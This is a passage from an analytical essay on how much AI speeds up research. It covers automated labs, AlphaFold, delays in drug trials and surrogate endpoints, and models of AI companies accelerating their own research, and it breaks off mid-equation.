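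The other method was usually random search, though, and few researchers choose experiments at random. In one comparison, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis and the software took ten, a factor of about 1.3. Another study compared a program with 50 expert chemists at raising the yield of the same reaction, with ten dimensions to search. The chemists' yields were 15% higher in the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program's average had passed theirs. The program found the best conditions available within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

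The choice of comparison greatly affects the estimated speed of a whole project. In the earlier example of a 100-week project, AI reduced 40 weeks of reasoning to 0.4 and left 60 weeks of laboratory work. If the software also cuts the number of experiments by a factor of 6, and laboratory time falls in proportion, the project takes 10.4 weeks and is 9.6 times as fast. If the factor is 1.3, because the researchers were already choosing experiments sensibly, the project takes about 46.6 weeks and is 2.1 times as fast. The speedup for a typical laboratory is probably between these two figures, and closer to the higher one when there are many settings to adjust.

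Only seven of the 33 figures behind the median come from new physical experiments, while the others come from replaying old data or from simulations. The seven have a higher median, 18, but three of them concern one group's work on tough structures. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on automated laboratories, but only about 40% included a benchmark, and teams with disappointing results may have been less likely to publish one.

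Faster results may also change the questions researchers ask. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that researchers lose interest when they have to wait three months for an answer, and tend to ask different questions when answers come quickly. That seems plausible, but counting experiments wouldn't capture this effect.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

The 50 chemists probably started well because they knew some chemistry, while the program had to learn from its results. A language model might be able to do both. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab …*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. The task was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. These mixtures have many interacting ingredients, so the best recipe is hard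 to find by intuition.

GPT-5 designed the experiments in batches. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, along with controls. A program rejected designs that broke the rules, for example by using an ingredient the laboratory didn't have. Robots then filled the plates, left the mixtures to react for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. It designed the first round using only what it had learned in training.

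Six rounds over six months covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, while the whole project covered 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and filled every well with only two sugars.

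It is much harder to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA and improved the bacterial extract. At the same time, GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Costs and yields improved sharply in that round, but the results don't show how much each change contributed. The record, set by another team's best recipe, is a fair standard for the product, but it doesn't show how well ordinary optimisation software or biochemists would have done with the same 36,000 mixtures. The researchers also work for the two companies whose products they were testing, which is a reason to want an independent comparison.

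Staff still had to prepare the ingredients, load the machines and write all the instructions for the robots. In the first round, GPT-5 flagged that results from copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40% in some cases. Staff changed the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately, testing some of them by hand, and the typical variation fell to 17%. This took the kind of practical skill that the novices lacked, and the laboratory needed it mainly at the beginning, to make thousands of later tests reliable. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients. Staff bought those they could, but most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale.

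The project took six months, although its six rounds of a 20-hour reaction needed only five days of reaction time. Even the last three rounds took two months, or nearly three weeks each. Part of the delay arose because one round could fill more than a hundred plates in a laboratory with other customers. The rest of the time presumably went on ingredients, repairs to the method and retesting the best mixtures, some of it by hand. Because the reaction is so quick, almost all of the six months was logistics, which a better-organised laboratory could reduce.

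OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it demonstrated the result on one protein in one cell-free system. Smith and colleagues also tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins and clearly detected six of them with a standard laboratory test. The size of the container affected the yield. The $422 mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes that people filled by hand, which is where the headline figure comes from, but only 0.29 in the plates the robots had used for their search.

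### The A-Lab dispute

The success of a cheaper mixture is easy to measure, because the protein glows. A laboratory that makes new materials also has to work out what it has made, and the A-Lab had problems with this. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

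Within six weeks, chemists at Princeton and University College London had posted a detailed criticism, later published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Their main objection concerned disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own places in a repeating pattern, while in a disordered one, two elements may share the same places more or less at random. The A-Lab's targets came from calculations that treat every crystal as ordered. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the materials the lab had reportedly made were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew.

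Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explain in an *Author Correction* that by "novel" they meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials". They also reanalysed the X-ray results by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. They removed one compound because it was in the software's training data, and now count 36 successes out of 57, with four more results listed as inconclusive.

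The A-Lab did make most of what it reported, if a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, as it does in the corrected paper. But the correction doesn't restore the claim that made the original paper exciting, that a robot laboratory had discovered dozens of new materials in under three weeks. Making powders to order is still useful, because chemists need a sample of a predicted material to test it. It took more than two years to establish what the robots had made in 17 days.

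### Animals, one-off tests and money

Handling powders and small volumes of liquid is among the easier tasks to automate, but Coley mentions problems with sticky powders, thick liquids and substances that decompose partway through. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or spilled sample at night can stop everything. The robots can't always restart themselves, so the system messages a graduate student, who can look through the cameras and try to fix the fault remotely. Scientific American also reports that the laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but gives no basis for the figure.

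Animal experiments are harder to speed up. Robots can clean cages, record behaviour and handle samples, but automation doesn't make mice mature faster. Even the 24-hour turnaround that the startup Capable announced helps only when a drug's first effects appear quickly.

One-off tests are also hard to automate because the set-up can take more time than the automation saves. If a new procedure takes 120 hours to program and debug and saves a technician two hours per run, the laboratory needs 60 runs to recover the time. A company that screens drugs will do that many in a morning, but a doctoral student may need only four. AI could help more by shortening set-up than by improving the robots themselves, if it cuts the 120 hours to five. At a Ginkgo event in early 2026, conference visitors typed suggestions for experiments in ordinary language, and the laboratory was running dozens of experiments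 that afternoon. This suggests that AI may be able to shorten set-up, though a demonstration by the seller isn't strong evidence.

Automated laboratories vary widely in cost. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California has a $1 million system for isolating microbes from cattle, which one engineer and one microbiologist run. Larger installations cost tens of millions of dollars. Smith and colleagues say that in laboratories like Ginkgo's, chemicals and disposable parts cost more than staff. Inexpensive AI reasoning can add to these costs, because a model can always propose more mixtures, and testing them means buying more ingredients.

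Some people in the field doubt that science most needs more experiments. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, argues that most Nobel-level discoveries were limited by intelligence rather than throughput, since they often came from connecting separate areas of biology. His argument is somewhat persuasive, though his company builds AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in making it. However, a scientist who connects two fields still needs a measurement to show that the connection is real.

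The American government is nevertheless funding automated laboratories. In December 2025 the energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. It belongs to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme with hundreds of millions of dollars in awards, part of which is meant to connect AI models with automated facilities and data at the national laboratories. The administration has cut other areas of research but made this one a priority, partly because it is concerned about Chinese biotechnology. A national security commission on biotechnology wants Congress to do more.

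Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, is working on common standards for equipment, software and data. These could be more useful than a new laboratory, because without them each site has to repeat the set-up work that makes one-off tests so expensive. Michael Witherell, who directs the laboratory that houses the A-Lab, says the task is to show that AI can double the pace of science. Doubling is far less than a factor of 100 and much closer to the measured gains.

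### Can prediction replace experiments?

If a computer could predict a result accurately enough, nobody would need to run the experiment. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is the best test of this so far. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes, many nearly as accurate as experiments, so prediction had a better chance of replacing experiments here than anywhere else.

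Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked for an effect of AlphaFold in the public archive of experimental protein structures and found almost none. Researchers kept adding structures at about the same rate, and leading journals kept publishing them. If the easy cases no longer needed experiments, one would expect experimenters to move to the proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, but there was little sign of this.

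Researchers used AlphaFold's predictions as an aid to experiments. Scientists have to calculate a protein's shape from X-ray measurements, and the calculation goes faster when they start from a similar shape. Before AlphaFold, that starting point came from a related protein whose structure was already known. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that among proteins with no such relative, the use of starting points rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of 2024, more than half of the structures found for these proteins used a starting point from AlphaFold. The predictions shortened the analysis, but researchers still had to do the laboratory work that came before it.

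This evidence is not conclusive. Hill and Stein suggest that structural biologists, many of whom have permanent posts, may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, in which case some of the experiments could be unnecessary. Better models, or more trust in the current ones, could still reduce the number of experiments. Another economist, Qian, found in 2026 that experimenters do move away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, especially those that few other researchers need, which conflicts with Hill and Stein's result. The steady total is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many structures researchers would have found without AlphaFold, and better equipment could have hidden a decline.

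The effect on other research is clearer. Before AlphaFold, only about 8% of the proteins in the curated database that Hill and Stein used had an experimental structure. They compared research on these proteins with research on the rest, for which AlphaFold's predictions provided new structural information. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by more than 35% by 2024. This measures a shift in attention rather than growth in research overall, since some of the new work may have replaced work on solved proteins. Still, it suggests that the lack of structures had limited research on these proteins.

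The same comparison shows no clear increase in early drug research on those proteins, although the data are noisy and leave out much of what companies do privately. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that binds to it, but isn't enough to determine whether that binding would help a patient. Biologists don't yet know this for most of these proteins.

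## Results that take years to arrive

Finding out whether a drug helps patients requires a trial in people, which often takes years. Feedback delay is the time between a research decision and the evidence that shows whether it was right. It limits research differently from cost, because a laboratory with more money can run more tests but can't observe a five-year outcome in three years.

### Counting learning cycles

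Suppose each round of a project takes d years to design, and its outcome takes another D years to appear. If each round depends on the last, the number of rounds in a period of T years is

N = T / (d + D)

rounded down to a whole number. With a five-year outcome and a year of design, ten years have room for one complete cycle. If AI reduced the design time to nothing, they would have room for two, and no further improvement in reasoning could add a third.

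| Delay before the outcome | Cycles in ten years if design takes a year | Cycles in ten years if design takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 2 |
| 1 year | 5 | 10 |
| 1 month | 9 | 120 |
| 1 day | 9 | 3,650 |

Fast design helps most where results already come quickly. Rounding makes the top row slightly overstate AI's benefit. Design took up a sixth of each six-year cycle, so removing it makes the cycles only 1.2 times as fast.

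With more money, a team can run more trials at once. Suppose it has to choose a drug target, then a dose, then a group of patients, with four options at each step. Working one step at a time takes 12 trials in three rounds. Testing every combination at once takes 64 trials in one round, which may be worthwhile if time matters more than money. However, this works only for options the team can list in advance. If the first trial shows that the drug harms people who also take a common painkiller, the team has to design the next trial around a problem nobody anticipated.

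Money can shorten some waits by paying for more patients in a trial. A trial that counts heart attacks will reach a given number sooner if it has more patients. But a side effect that takes four years to develop won't appear any sooner with extra patients.

### Why drug trials take so long

Companies usually test a new drug in people in three phases. The table gives the FDA's figures, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports them.

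| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in many people? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the pass rates for each phase suggests that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators eventually approve about 12%, a share that has hardly changed in decades. By either estimate, the wait for trial results usually ends with the drug failing.

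Clinical trials are slow partly because hospitals enrol patients gradually, as suitable people turn up and agree to take part. Each patient's follow-up period starts separately, so a trial that recruits for 18 months and follows everyone for 12 needs 30 months to get its last reading. Blekhman points out that even before human trials, some animal models of disease give no useful result until the animals have aged.

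So far AI has helped more with the work before trials. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk says it used to need about eight cycles of designing, making and testing new molecules, at eight weeks each, and now needs three cycles of four weeks, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*. If the cycles run one after another, that is 12 weeks instead of 64. Reducing both the number of cycles and their length is the kind of gain that avoids the limit set by Amdahl's law. But bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years by the industry's estimate, so saving a year shortens the project by only 7 to 10%.

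### The record of drugs discovered with AI

In 2024 the consulting firm BCG published the first industry-wide analysis of how AI-discovered drugs do in clinical trials. In phase 1, 80 to 90% of them succeeded, compared with an average of 40 to 65% for other drugs, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, but that figure is based on a small number of drugs.

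The phase 1 result looked impressive, and because phase 1 mostly tests safety, it may well mean that AI helps chemists avoid toxic molecules. But the lead shrinks to between 10 and 20 percentage points when the comparison is the FDA's figure of 70%. The phase 2 rate, which is better evidence of whether researchers chose the right target, was only slightly above the FDA's 33%.

Newer figures are somewhat better. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI advance 45% of their drugs from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. The data are again limited, and companies that use AI may choose easier diseases or better-understood targets. If the gap is real and the FDA's rates hold for the other phases, a company would need about 12 candidates for each one that passes all three phases, instead of about 18. That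 would save a great deal of money, but each successful drug would still take as long to test.

Rentosertib is a good test case because AI helped both choose its target and design the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. *AI Meets IPF*, a post by scientists who worked on the drug, says that the project reached human testing 30 months after it began. It also concedes that this speed does not matter unless the drug succeeds in trials.

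The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about equal size, which took either a placebo or rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, and patients kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested whether the drug was safe, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

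AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. The plausible range for the treated group was a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 mL, and for the placebo group it ran from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. These ranges overlap, and with about 18 people in each group, a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. Results on quality of life were inconclusive. Cruwys, an outside expert interviewed by Drug Discovery News, was cautiously optimistic about the target but wanted to know more about how rentosertib interacts with the two drugs that many of these patients already take. The trial gave good reason to run a larger one, which the researchers called for.

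The first patient in the bigger trial received a dose in September 2026. Its target is 320 patients at 47 centres in China, and its main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines over a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval "under favorable conditions", says Insilico Medicine (2026). Each patient's treatment lasts 52 weeks, so recruitment, analysis and the regulator's review take up two or three of those years. Better organisation could presumably shorten these stages, but not the 52 weeks of treatment.

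Another drug, zasocitinib, is much closer to approval. It treats plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin. The Japanese company Takeda says that the FDA has accepted its application, which includes results from nearly 3,000 patients, and plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027. In two phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on the drug improved by at least 90% on a standard scale by week 16, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). These are large effects, and in psoriasis they can be seen within weeks. It is less clear whether this is a success for AI, because Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation together with machine learning, and people disagree about how much AI must be involved for a drug to be called an AI drug.

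As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. In March, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in trials, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most were at an early stage. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count, told CNA that he expects many more to enter trials over the next few years but doubts that regulators will approve them any sooner.

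### Early measures in place of late outcomes

Researchers can learn faster by measuring a surrogate endpoint, something that changes before the outcome patients care about. For example, regulators approved the liver drug resmetirom based on biopsies taken at 12 months. In ten years, a team could run ten rounds that each took 12 months, but only two that each took the resmetirom trial's full 54 months. Forced vital capacity is also partly a surrogate, because patients mainly want to live longer and feel less breathless.

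A surrogate is misleading when a drug changes it without changing the disease. Novartis developed pelacarsen to lower lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood and that doctors associate with heart disease. The drug lowers it, but in September 2026 the company said that a late-stage trial had found no reduction in the risk of a major heart attack or stroke. If the blood test had been the only measure, the drug would have looked like a success, and other companies might have spent years building on the mistake. Faster feedback can therefore be worse than slow feedback if it is wrong too often. One trial doesn't show that lipoprotein(a) is harmless, since treatment may need to start earlier or last longer.

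### Better tests or more candidates?

Drug researchers use cells as substitutes for mice, mice for people, and small trials for large ones. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) worked out how much the quality of these substitutes matters. They call this quality predictive validity and measure it as the correlation between how candidates score on a test and how they do in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is useless.

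In their model, the test scores and the true results each follow a bell curve, and a laboratory keeps only the candidates that score above some threshold. Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients, the correlation between test scores and true results is 0.5, and the laboratory keeps the top one in 1,000. About 23% of those it keeps would work. If it screens ten times as many and keeps only the top one in 10,000, the share rises to about 35%. Improving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6, with no extra screening, also raises the share from 23% to about 35%.

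When the correlation is 0.1, ten times as much screening raises the share only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Scannell and Bosley find that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than a tenfold increase in screening and can even offset a hundredfold change. Yet they suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference that small as noise.

Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. If one drug candidate in ten would succeed and each test passes the top tenth, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one success for every 14 candidates. Two tests in a row at 0.7 find one for every 33, and three at 0.6 find one for every 70, because each extra test also rejects some good drugs.

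Scannell and Bosley use this to explain why drug research became less productive even as its tools improved. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years. Yet in the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. They hypothesize that once a good disease model has led to effective treatments, researchers move on to diseases that still lack them, where the available models are often worse. Stroke may be an extreme case. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a 2023 review, found no evidence that animal results carried over to stroke patients, despite massive investment.

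The hypothesis is hard to test. Nobody can give hundreds of unselected drugs to both animals and people, so estimates of the true correlations are educated guesses. The long decline may also have other causes, such as the difficulty of improving on drugs that already work well. The arithmetic is more certain, and it implies that an AI system that proposes ten times as many molecules may add less than one that is slightly better at predicting what happens in patients.

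### Removing failures and rounds

Optimists can use the same argument. If AI improves prediction, companies will run fewer trials that fail, and the waiting time per successful drug will fall even if no single trial gets shorter. At the FDA's phase 3 success rate, a company that tested one drug after another would need three or four trials for each success. If each trial took three years, each success would take about 11 years, and doubling the success rate would halve that time.

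Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, a company that simulates trials, told KSL that the industry should ask "how to run fewer trials that are going to fail". Some AI simulations take a month or less. In July 2026, another company, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its forecasts for several well-known trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were right. Sharing the forecasts in advance makes them much better evidence than explanations given afterwards. Still, coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. The wrong forecast was for pelacarsen, which suggests that the same surrogate can lead both people and simulations to wrong predictions.

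AI can sometimes remove a whole round of testing. Sanofi says its methods let it skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, and saved at least a year. Adaptive trials can also save time. Researchers look at the results at planned points and may drop a weak dose or assign more patients to a better one, instead of waiting to start a new trial. This works well when results arrive during recruitment. If recruitment takes two years and the outcome takes five, recruitment ends before there are any results to adapt to, unless researchers rely on a surrogate measure that gives earlier results.

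Together, these methods could save a lot of time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, as Blekhman notes. If the important outcomes take five years to appear, 5 to 10 years allows only one or two rounds of testing. The prediction can therefore come true only if most questions can be answered faster, or if AI can predict the slow results well enough that few rounds are necessary. This seems more likely for psoriasis than for heart disease.

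### Training AI systems on late results

Feedback delay also makes it hard to teach an AI system research judgement, the skill of choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort. AI companies often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can often score attempts at mathematics and programming tasks almost at once. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where systems have to learn from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback".

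The three problems make one another worse. Suppose a better way of choosing candidates would raise their chance of approval from 10% to 12%. Detecting that difference reliably would take the outcomes of about 3,800 candidates from each method. Detecting even a doubling to 20% would take about 200 from each, more than all the AI-enabled candidates in trials in March 2026. By contrast, a computer could test that many pieces of software in minutes. When a trial fails, the cause may be the target, the molecule, the dose, the choice of patients or bad luck, so researchers can't tell from the result which decision to change.

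By the time a clinical trial's result arrives, the company will probably have replaced the model that made the decision. Newer models can still learn from the record, since every trial produces blood tests, scans and reports of side effects as well as a pass or a fail. Old trials are hard to use as practice, though, because a model may already have read how they ended, and then its good choices wouldn't be evidence of good judgement.

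Trainers could score proposals sooner by using expert ratings, but these are another surrogate. A model that learns from them may get better at writing proposals that experts like, whether or not the research would succeed. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, expects AI to take over tasks whose reward signal is clear and easy to obtain, and asks how anyone would train a system to do "good science". Even judging a drug requires someone to decide how to weigh its benefits against its side effects, its cost and how many people can get it.

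People face much the same difficulty. If a drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, a scientist who works on one at a time can see at most four through in a 40-year career. Scientists also learn from colleagues and from smaller results along the way, but their judgement about which drugs will help patients may be less reliable than their years of experience suggest.

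## Computing power and human direction in AI companies' own research

Research that improves AI avoids most of these delays. Its experiments run on computers, many produce a score within hours or days, and nobody has to recruit patients. If cheap reasoning can greatly speed up any experimental field, it should speed up this one. But the experiments use large amounts of computing power, and people still decide what the AI agents should work on.

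### From an idea to a finished model

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well or succeeds at set tasks. A researcher with an idea for improving this process, such as a better way to filter the training text, usually tests it on a small model first. She trains the model with and without the change and compares the results. If the change helps, she repeats the comparison on larger models. Changes that still help go into the final training run, which produces the model the company releases.

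According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers also have to write tests of the model's performance, build software that can run trials at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fit the successful ideas into one run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

Experimental compute is the computing power used for trial runs rather than the final run. Companies can easily use more of it than the final run takes. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas with a thousandth of the final run's computing power each, then the best 50 with a fiftieth each, then the best five with a fifth each. Each round uses as much as the final run, so the trials take three quarters of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that puts the share even higher at OpenAI. By that estimate, only about 10% of the company's research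 and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on training that didn't directly shape a released model.

### When small tests mislead

A small trial saves money only if its result also holds for large models. Citing work by Gundlach and others, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for models as large as the leading ones. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 8 for small models and 98 for large ones. Some of the most valuable improvements may therefore look unimpressive in a small test, and a company that relied on small tests alone might discard them.

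Small experiments can also overstate how well a method will work on larger models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, describes a project in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for matching the weak model's own performance, to 100%, for matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% after roughly a week. The agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of agent time in total and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, so large experiments were still necessary.

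### A feedback loop and its threshold

AI research produces systems that can help with further AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power.

Their model has three main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when developers can train an AI system to the same level with half the computing power. For the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Capabilities, C, are what the trained system can do. Research effort, R, combines human researchers, computing power for experiments, and AI agents.

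Better algorithms make a model more capable for the same computing power, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each of these links has an elasticity:

- c is the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%.
- k is the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%.
- e is the percentage by which the yearly amount of improvement in A rises when research effort rises by 1%.

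Existing efficiency can also make further improvements easier or harder to find. If A is 1% higher and effort stays the same, the yearly improvement changes by d%. For growth to accelerate, the yearly improvement has to rise faster than A itself, which requires

d + e·k·c > 1

Studies of older industries, and of software, put d below 1. Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by 1 − d then gives

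(e/(1 − d)) · k · c > 1

The first factor is the return to research, which is low if good ideas run out quickly. The condition multiplies three factors together, so one low factor can keep the whole loop below the threshold even if the other two are high.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They put the return to research at about 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the product of the return to research, c and k to exceed 1, k has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would need to raise Anthropic's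 research productivity by 15%.

The estimate of the actual figure starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not shown that AI clearly helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

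Feedback below the threshold still speeds up research. With these numbers, the product is about 0.56. Suppose a company permanently adds 1% to its research effort, which eventually raises efficiency by 1%. The better models then add 0.56% to research effort, which raises efficiency by another 0.56%, then about 0.32%, and so on. Each round adds less than the one before, whereas above the threshold each would add more. The gains total about 2.3%, more than twice the original 1%.

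### How much the 9% can bear

The fourfold gain is the weakest number in this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate, and it describes the productivity of staff, who are only one part of research effort. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff and computing power combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and staff have a weight of a third, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

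The 9% figure could also be too low for late 2026. It averages over a period in which AI's usefulness was probably rising, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't report the share itself, which matters a great deal here.

The paper also estimates k by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents by a number for how well more capable agents substitute for more agents. Studies from 2023 suggest that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more index point is worth as much as running 16 to 35% more agents. A company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold if the number is 0.3, and would fall just short even if it spent the whole budget if the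 number is 0.15. The threshold therefore looks some way off, though the studies are old and concern much weaker models.

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is fair given how uncertain the numbers are, but the numbers also don't give strong reason to expect such an acceleration soon.

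The simple condition also leaves out revenue. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips, and the total supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues add this revenue loop in a fuller version of the model, where it makes a lasting acceleration easier to reach. The revenue loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to raise the money and build data centres.

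Time is another limit. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it leads to in the next generation of models. Suppose each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large, and the full cycle takes six months. The gain can then grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however fast the research in between. A company that wants faster growth has to shorten the cycle or get more from each one. Burtsev also allows for gains that never speed up later research because reviewers can't keep up, the company lacks capacity to test them, or they don't work in the next model.

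### Growth spurts

AI agents are likely to help with some parts of training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt, an acceleration that starts and then stops. Suppose training depends on two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, with efficiencies A1 and A2. Overall efficiency is then given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI improves only the second process, while A1 stays at 1.

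| A2 | Overall efficiency, A | Gain in A from 1% more A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

A hundredfold improvement in the second process doesn't quite double overall efficiency. A threefold improvement already gives half of the possible gain, so an observer would see fast progress at first and might reasonably expect it to continue. This is Amdahl's law applied to the feedback loop. Progress speeds up again if AI starts to improve the first process too.

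Agents should help most with changes a computer can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Agents may help less with testing new model designs, which takes much more computing power.

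METR found smaller gains when it set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training programmers had already heavily optimised. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements were also expensive, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. The factor of 52 may therefore reflect the slowness of the starting code as much as the speedup possible in a company's real training.

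### Can researchers replace computing power?

With a fixed supply of chips, progress can keep accelerating only if more reasoning can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

During this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If it can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared the ratio of research compute to staff, K/H, with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power, w/r:

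ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

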